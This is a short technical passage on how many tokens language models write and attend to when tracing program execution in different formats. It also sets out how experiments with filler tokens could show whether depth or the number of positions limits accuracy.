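The computation needed to write out execution depends on the format. Suppose a program has 100 lines and five variables, one of which changes on each line, and a name and its value take four tokens. A trace of all variables is 2,000 tokens long, and a trace of only the changed variables is 400. If the model instead keeps a single state and rewrites it after each line, it also writes 2,000 tokens in total, but at most 40 of them, the old state and the new one, are in context at once. With the full trace, the average token attends to about 1,000 earlier trace tokens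 as well as the program. Researchers should therefore report both the number of tokens written and the amount of text each one attends to.

If depth is the main constraint, accuracy with filler should stay close to that of direct answers as programs grow longer, and only written traces should remain accurate. If filler raises accuracy most of the way to that of written traces, the main constraint was the number of positions available for computation.
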